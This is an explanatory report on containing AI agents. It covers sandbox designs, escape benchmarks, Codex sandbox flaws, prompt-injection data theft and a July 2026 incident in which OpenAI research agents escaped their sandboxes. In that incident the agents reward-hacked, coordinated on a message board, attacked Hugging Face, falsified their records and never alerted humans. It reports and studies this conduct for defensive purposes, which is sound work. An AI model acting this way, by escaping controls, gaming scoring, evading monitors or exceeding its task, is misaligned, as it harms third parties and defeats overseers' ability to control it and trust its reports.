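Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company combines these layers. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where the operating system applies process limits. The agent can read files but can change only those in the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Commands within these limits mostly run without approval, so the number of approval requests fell by 84%. The weak point is a program outside the sandbox that decides whether the limits apply to each command.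 An injection or a careless approval can make this program run a command without the limits.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users are less likely to understand the commands they would be approving. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has shared, and the user's credentials stay in the host's password store.

Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach matters even when nobody has tampered with its data. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, a detector would have had little to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits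 on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in two stages. The setup stage can use the network and any secrets the user has supplied. The system then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

No single layer covers every threat. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) reports two attacks run against three setups: Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine; OpenShell, Nvidia software that applies process limits and network rules; and both together.

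| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an unapproved address | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use a known kernel flaw to alter another container's files | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the virtual machine product, and its staff ran the attack commands themselves, so the test does not show how often an agent would succeed. But the pattern of results is what one would expect from the designs, because a virtual machine does not filter network traffic by destination and OpenShell's limits depend on a secure kernel.

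### How sandboxes fail

The simplest failure is misconfiguration, where an administrator leaves open something the sandbox should have closed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 found a Docker control interface that had been left open. A related failure is excess privilege, where the agent has a permission it doesn't need. For example, an agent with the right to load code into the kernel can escape its container without exploiting a bug.

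A correctly configured sandbox can still contain software flaws. If a flaw is already public, the operator can usually install a fix, though it may be slow to reach them. The operator can only guard against undiscovered flaws by exposing less software to the agent or adding another layer of isolation in case one fails.

Sandboxes can also fail through services they are meant to allow. Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its network rules permitted those connections. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The upload passed the network check because it went to an approved address.

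Anthropic now treats an approved address as permission to use every function available there. Its fix checks whose key a request carries as well as where the request is going. OpenAI's agents also left their sandbox through an approved service in July 2026, in their case by exploiting a flaw in a package proxy (GitLab, *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can*, 2026).

An agent can also get around a sandbox indirectly, through trusted programs on the user's computer. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report escapes and bypasses in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. For example, the sandbox might correctly let an agent edit a project's settings file, and a code editor with the user's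 full permissions might then act on the new settings.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well models can break out of containers. As a safeguard, each container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. To pass, the model must submit a secret string from a file in that virtual machine, outside the container. Software checks for an exact match, so a model cannot pass by claiming to have escaped.

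The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a planted weakness. They cover three parts of a container system: the orchestration software that manages groups of containers, the runtime that creates each container, and the kernel.

| Part of the system | Misconfiguration or excess privilege | Known flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Runtime | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Kernel | 1 | 5 | 6 |
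| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The known flaws became public between 2016 and 2024. A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for difficulty, based largely on how long a specialist would need. Two more experts rated the scenarios independently, and ratings of the same scenario never differed by more than two points.

Marchand and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with five attempts per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They told each model that it was in a container and had to escape, but not which weakness to look for. Each model had a command line, a network connection and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container, but no search tool.

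OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well on the easy scenarios and failed all of the hardest ones.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Specialist's estimated time | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0% |

Opus's overall score implies that it succeeded in nearly every attempt at the six easiest scenarios. A model with a perfect record on those, 40% on the next seven and no successes on the last five would score

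(6 × 1 + 7 × 0.4 + 5 × 0) / 18 ≈ 0.49.

All six of the easiest scenarios involve misconfiguration or excess privilege. A developer could easily make these mistakes when setting up an agent in a hurry, and can fix them without a software patch.

Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 16%. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens, and it often stopped to ask for authorisation, so its score may reflect reluctance as well as ability. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

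### More computation and unintended routes

Each doubling of the number of tokens a model could use raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around $1 each, so an attacker could afford to make many.

This trend is an average across scenarios, and individual scenarios differed. In some, nearly all successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that a model needs to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. Longer attempts help in those scenarios. In others, successful attempts ranged from short to long, so several separate attempts may be a better use of the same token budget. A model's failure to escape with a small budget does not show that the container is secure.

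Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that identified the weakness. The hints helped both models greatly when they used fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness had been a large part of the difficulty. With more tokens, the hints roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

During development, models found unintended escape routes. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions one, while the paper describes four. In two of them, a model used default login credentials for the virtual machine, which it could reach over the network from the container. One model had learned in training that the software came with a publicly known key. In the other two, the model exploited a different flaw in the same outdated kernel, one that was easier to use than the planted flaw.

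The designers closed these routes and read transcripts of successful attempts to look for more. The default credentials are a particularly useful warning because security specialists left them in place while building a test of sandbox security.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The prompt in SandboxEscapeBench told models to escape and described the work as authorised research for an ethical security company. The scores therefore measure the models' ability to escape, not how often they would try during ordinary work. Nobody monitored the containers or tried to stop the attempts, which made escape easier than it might be in a well-run company. However, the agents used a simple design without web search or long-term memory, and a better design might have raised their scores.

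Because the weaknesses were planted, a 50% score also does not mean a 50% chance of escaping from a well-configured container. A separate benchmark, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, includes a container with default settings and no planted flaw. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, escaped from five of seven containers with planted weaknesses but not from the default one. It got data past network restrictions in all three tests of that ability. The prompts included hints, so its success on those tests is weaker evidence than its failure to escape the default container.

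### Later models

Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in all 18 scenarios, including the five that no earlier model had escaped. It succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts (84%). The earlier models had a fortieth as many tokens, so the higher limit may explain part of the improvement.

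| Model | Failed attempts out of 90 | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Many of these failures happened because the model crashed its own sandbox while attempting an escape. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in practice, it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything else. But the crashes make it hard to tell whether a model had reached the limit of its ability. The benchmark also can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, because Mythos Preview failed only when it crashed its sandbox.

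SandboxEscapeBench tests containers and known flaws. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a harder test from August 2026, in which a researcher at a security firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The researcher counted three escapes.

In the first case, the agent built an attack on a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. The attack crashed the host before the agent could read the target file, so the attempt failed, but the researcher thought it would have succeeded with a little more work. After a kernel update, the agent escaped through flaws in the software that connected the virtual machine to the network. Fixes for these flaws existed but had not reached the researcher's version of Linux.

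The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. This time, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped by combining four flaws. Three were previously unknown. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth without recognising it as a security problem, so the fix had not reached users of older versions.

This was one person's test on one computer. The researcher had switched off some of the processor's security protections, although the successful escapes did not rely on that. The agent started outside the virtual machine and connected to it, so a crash would not end the test. Still, the result undermines a common assumption that a virtual machine can contain any agent, particularly if the virtual machine runs on software that is slow to receive updates.

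### A malicious repository in Codex

A coding agent often works on repositories, which are folders containing a project's code and its history. Anyone can publish a repository, and the agent reads its text and runs its code. A malicious repository can therefore supply both the untrusted input and the means to exploit a weak sandbox.

In April 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed that Codex did not properly isolate its environment for running JavaScript, a flaw numbered ZDI-26-305. If a user had Codex process a repository containing malicious JavaScript, the code could leave the sandbox and run with the user's permissions. It could then reach anything the user could, such as files from other projects.

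The attack does not fit neatly into either of the two threats. The attacker's input is code, and the advisory does not mention planted instructions or say the model must be deceived. A prompt injection in the same repository could make an agent more likely to run the code, but an agent might also run it as part of an ordinary task, so a defence that only looks for suspicious instructions could miss the attack.

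Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company TrendAI, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 24 February. OpenAI said on 6 April that it had reproduced the behaviour, but a week later it rejected the report as outside its reward programme. When Zero Day Initiative said it did not want a reward and asked when a fix would be ready, OpenAI replied that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 28 April without a fix. The only protection it recommended was to restrict use of Codex.

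No public record links a later update to ZDI-26-305. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, reviewed Codex's releases from 30 April to 18 June and listed 12 changes to its security boundaries, none identified as a fix for this flaw. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw without saying so, or the affected feature may never have reached most users.

OpenAI did fix several similar flaws. One fix Rapoport lists was to the command for reviewing edits to a project, which could run programs chosen by the repository's settings. A developer could trigger malicious code just by checking what had changed. Codex does not update itself, so anyone using an older version remains exposed.

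Researchers reported other flaws in June that attackers could exploit by getting a user to open a malicious folder. OpenAI had fixed them by September, when Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) disclosed one that involved configuration files. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes an earlier flaw, in which Codex could treat a folder path written by the model as the area where the sandbox should allow changes, even if the path was outside the user's project. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0, which checks the sandbox boundary independently.

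### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Correct settings and timely updates would prevent many container escapes. For agents that run unchecked code, operators can also put a stronger barrier between the container and the host's kernel. The two main options are a user-space kernel and a small virtual machine.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. When code in the container tries to open a file or a network connection, this program intercepts the request and handles as much of it as it can, so the code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which Anthropic uses to run code for its chat service. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the host still handles some requests.

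*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor's extra step added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence roughly 20% to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so users would hardly notice the network delay. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that the slowdown is greater for programs that make many requests to the kernel. Compiling a large project could be one such case.

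Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, simulates very few devices, which leaves an attacker less software to search for flaws. Trail of Bits also ran GPT-5.6-Cyber against Firecracker. The agent crashed the host through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time.

Virtual machines have drawbacks in speed and memory use. In a web-server test, *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata handled the fewest requests of the container types compared, though the test concerned specialised Arm security hardware and may not reflect ordinary servers. *ParaCell* (2026) reports that an agent's memory use rises and falls sharply, and that virtual machines generally can't both adjust to these changes quickly and use memory efficiently.

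Sandboxes can also make an agent less useful. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that a hardware boundary gets in the way of tasks that involve the host. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software could not see what was happening in the virtual machine.

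| Technology | Barrier between the agent's code and the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Shared kernel with restricted access | Few, but a kernel flaw can expose the host |
| User-space kernel | A program that handles most kernel requests | Slower file access and kernel-heavy work |
| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | Start-up time, memory, and harder access to the host |

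The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it, according to Marchand and colleagues. The available tests support using more than a container, but they are a poor basis for ranking the alternatives. None tests the same capable agent against all three technologies, and many of the comparisons come from people selling or proposing one of the products.

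Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports no escapes from the company's own product in the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. Edera ran only 14 of them on a live system and judged the other four from the product's design, because it lacked the vulnerable component. Even a perfect result would mainly show that old flaws in Docker and Linux do not work against different software, and would leave open how the product would fare against an agent that can find new flaws, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did.

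Anthropic's experience suggests that the choice of sandbox technology may matter less than the software around it. The company says that gVisor and its virtual machine software have been dependable, but that the network proxy it wrote itself failed. This is also a company's account of its own products, though here the company admits a fault.

A more ambitious design protects the supervisor, the software that enforces the rules, from the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines and uses processor security features to isolate them from each other and from the host. The supervisor holds the agent's credentials, handles all of its files and network traffic, and keeps a log. Even if the agent takes over its own virtual machine, it cannot change the rules or erase the log.

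The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, built a prototype and estimated its overhead on a development board. The channel between the two virtual machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. The researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, which spend much of their time waiting for a model. Airlock still depends on the security of the supervisor's code and the processor, and it does not prevent an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow.

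## Recorded escapes, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a restricted computer during a safety test and reached the internet. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Anthropic had instructed the model to try to escape. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted about its exploits on several public but hard-to-find websites, according to Futurism.

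Anthropic did not consider this a full escape. In footnotes reproduced in a forum post, *claude mythos preview system card*, the company explains that the test computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Mythos Preview did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal services. Like SandboxEscapeBench, the test mainly showed what a model could do when told to escape. Three months later, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes without being told to.

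### Warning signs in May and June

The fullest account of the July 2026 incident is OpenAI's technical report, published that August. The company's research sandboxes were meant to control agents' internet access, and many allowed none. Agents that needed software packages got them through a shared internal service. Over about two months, agents used this service to exchange messages and to escape their sandboxes.

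On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, since it depended on files the agent could not download. The agent attacked the package service to try to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes soon found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

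On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity continued until it knocked the service offline late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service. The responders shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then blocked the flaw the agents had used and set up a clean copy of the service. But the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating through the original service, or how much that mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

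### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and created a new message board. Several guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tests. Two days later, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

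Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which agents were now attacking too. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security software.

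OpenAI first connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating an alert about activity in its own systems. That day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### The causes OpenAI names

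In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI found that agents looked for other ways to get the answer. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a result without doing the task as its developers intended.

OpenAI traced the habit to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own results with those of a hidden original. It broke into the original's storage, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the site had no such function. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that both cheating and unauthorised probing had increased over training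 runs behind the model that led the attack.

That model was an internal research prototype, trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Persistence became a problem when a task had no apparent solution. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

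(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, though not necessarily all of them. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, perhaps because agents sometimes got the right answer another way.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work longer, and OpenAI had given some of them far more computation than its products allow. Training on an official collaboration tool seems to have encouraged the agents to improvise their own channels when that tool was unavailable.

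The combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents had already led agents onto the internet in May. That made it less unexpected by July, though OpenAI calls it "rare and unexpected".

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI also let outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

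OpenAI's report describes agents searching for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most had a different main motive. Within hours of creating the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected a second check of their transcripts (the records of what they had done) to reject any answer they had not obtained through the intended flaw.

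OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scoring system and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

The investigators studied motives by having AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have more than one motive.

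| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring system or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
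| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scoring system, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. The results add to OpenAI's explanation but do not rule out that some agents were simply looking for answers.

Agents also falsified their own records to prepare for the check they expected. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those reviewed, the recorded commands or results did not match what had happened. The investigators found only small tests and saw no sign that any agent had managed to erase earlier entries. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the true share could be higher.

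The agents' reasoning was mostly about deceiving automated checks and rarely about deceiving people. Still, some agents submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, although it had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

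### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, although OpenAI had planned for two days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. They did not discover until this last visit that agents had successfully falsified records.

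Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one of its summaries did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

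OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded the warning signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the role of training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they noted it.

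Some readers objected to these terms, arguing that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. Finally, they objected to using a model that had taken part in the attack to analyse the evidence.

METR's own proposals support some of this criticism. The Decoder reported that, shortly after the incident, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model and did not investigate its training. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions,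 but they stand by their conclusions.

The restrictions affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace a random sample of messages, but the explanation of how training produced the behaviour relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

### Instructions from other agents

The incident was a sandbox escape, but no outsider planted text to cause it. The first agents attacked the package service because they were stuck on their tasks, much as o1 in 2024 used an exposed interface to finish its exercise.

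Once the message board existed, however, its messages changed what other agents did. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One reasoned, "We should obey collective," before agreeing to an experiment that would probably make it fail.

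These messages fit the broad definition of prompt injection because they led models to follow instructions that neither OpenAI nor any user intended. Unlike in the usual attack, the senders were other agents working on the same test, and the recipients often had their own reasons to cooperate. Messages between agents can also pass on an outsider's injection, but there is no sign that this happened here.

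The agents also had trouble knowing whom to trust. On 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. A signature could show which agent had sent an instruction, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had authorised it.

A defence against prompt injection might have slowed recruitment if it had made agents treat the board as untrusted. It would not have stopped the agents that built the board, because they had started looking for a way to escape before they received any messages. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which addresses the recruitment but not the original escape.

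### Safeguards that were absent or failed

OpenAI had left some safeguards out of the tests, while others were present but failed.

| Safeguard | State during the incident | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Absent, so that the tests would measure full ability | Stronger isolation for tests that run without them |
| Product system prompts and review of risky tool calls | Absent | More training and testing of the models' behaviour |
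| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Focused on internal coding agents rather than research tests | Extended to training and tests of leading models |
| Limits on internet access | Failed when agents got out through the package service | No internet access for high-risk work, apart from a restricted cache, and two separate layers of network controls |
| Separation between agents | Failed because agents shared the package service | Package service removed from research sandboxes |
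| Isolation of each agent's code | Failed when agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers | Virtual machines required for high-risk code, with other barriers in case one fails |
| Response to alerts | Failed when staff let the June run continue and overlooked the message board in July | Staff expected to pause a test if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes |

OpenAI also stopped all use of the research prototype on 25 July, and it is building tools to shut down groups of tests quickly. Some other changes are still in progress. For example, OpenAI intends to eventually monitor reasoning in every task in which a model can use tools.

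### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and that its filters would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym work. Wijk and colleagues also think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. But OpenAI turns these filters off when it tests how well a model can hack, so they cannot protect the next test of that kind.

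OpenAI also built a new test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from its products could cut the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. (One passage of the report attributes this result to ChatGPT's setup and another to that of Codex.)

This would be a large improvement, but perhaps not enough when so many agents run at once. If the same reduction applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain. Seven agents could do much less together, and the attack might have stalled, but a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

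The evidence for automatic review is less precise. A second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but does not give the number of runs or the false alarm rate. A similar reviewer at Anthropic missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. OpenAI recommends the feature to its customers, so some may not use it.

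Detection would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. The alert on 27 June led them to the message board, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so success on a case the company had already studied is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a new one. The rule that staff should pause a test when in doubt addresses the June failure more directly.

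Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited that report in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which Bonta calls a public nuisance under state law. Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

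OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. METR's wider research gives this some support. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the study. The incidents included sandbox escapes and less serious acts such as faking results, and the count does not measure how often agents misbehave.

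Similar behaviour at other companies does not show that they had an attack on this scale. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The strongest evidence in OpenAI's report that it could have foreseen the attack is that staff had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access by the end of May.

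## How a risk register is built: a Singapore government example

An organisation with many agents would struggle to write a new list of risks for each one. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes a ready-made register that teams can adapt, as part of its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. According to GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the team that developed the framework took advice from other government bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency.

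*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains the method, provides a draft register of 46 risks and applies it to two imaginary agents. It includes the scores and reasons for one agent, which show why a team would keep a threat such as prompt injection on its list or drop it.

### The parts of a risk

Each risk in the framework combines an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard.

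| Part | Meaning | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Where the risk starts | 4 components (model, tools, instructions, memory), 3 aspects of design (how agents connect, what they may access, how people monitor them) and 13 capabilities |
| Failure mode | How the system goes wrong | The agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions |
| Hazard | The harm that results | 4 kinds of security harm, such as a data breach, and 5 kinds of safety harm, such as misinformation |

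A capability is something the agent can do by itself with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* points out that an agent with a command line but no permission to run commands lacks the capability. GovTech prefers capabilities to individual tools because many tools do the same job, and one tool can do several jobs. A separate set of rules for every tool would soon be out of date.

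The 20 elements, 3 failure modes and 9 hazards can be combined in 540 ways. Some combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or real cases support. Prompt injection through a website easily qualifies. Its element is internet and search access, its failure mode is manipulation by an outsider, and it could lead to any of the hazards.

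This test keeps the register short and stops teams from filling it with speculation. It also means a new kind of failure gets an entry only after someone has demonstrated it and GovTech has noticed.

### Prompt injection in the register

The draft has three entries for prompt injection, one for each route by which the text arrives, and several closely related ones.

| Entry | What happens | Controls listed beside it |
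|---|---|---|
| RISK-006: tool poisoning | An attacker alters or replaces a tool | Test new tool servers in a sandbox; use only trusted developers |
| RISK-009: unsanitised inputs in system instructions | Untrusted text gets into the system prompt | Put delimiters around it; have a separate model extract only the necessary details |
| RISK-010: poisoned memory | The agent saves malicious or false information and relies on it later | Restrict and filter what it can save; log changes |
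| RISK-034: malicious websites | The agent follows instructions planted in a web page | Use search services that return structured results; scan for injections; favour reputable sites |
| RISK-036: computer use | The agent follows instructions shown on a screen | Let a person stop it immediately; have a person take over to enter sensitive data |
| RISK-044: malicious files or data | The agent follows instructions planted in a file or other data | Favour reputable sites in search results; log system health and raise alerts |

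Organising the entries this way helps a team check every route into its agent, but it can split one attack between several rows, so a manager who reads only one row may see only part of the attack. The theft of Priya's sales figures would be split this way. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* classes sending email without supervision as "official communication", and its two entries for that capability concern inaccurate promises and misleading people about who wrote a message. The planted email would come under RISK-044 instead, and the loss of the figures under RISK-043, which covers exposure of sensitive data.

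GovTech gives each control a level. Teams must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. Delimiters are a Level 0 control for RISK-009, although they only halved the attack success rate in Microsoft's early tests and attackers can forge them. GovTech warns that delimiters are "not a complete defence", according to a copy of the December 2025 register in LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*.

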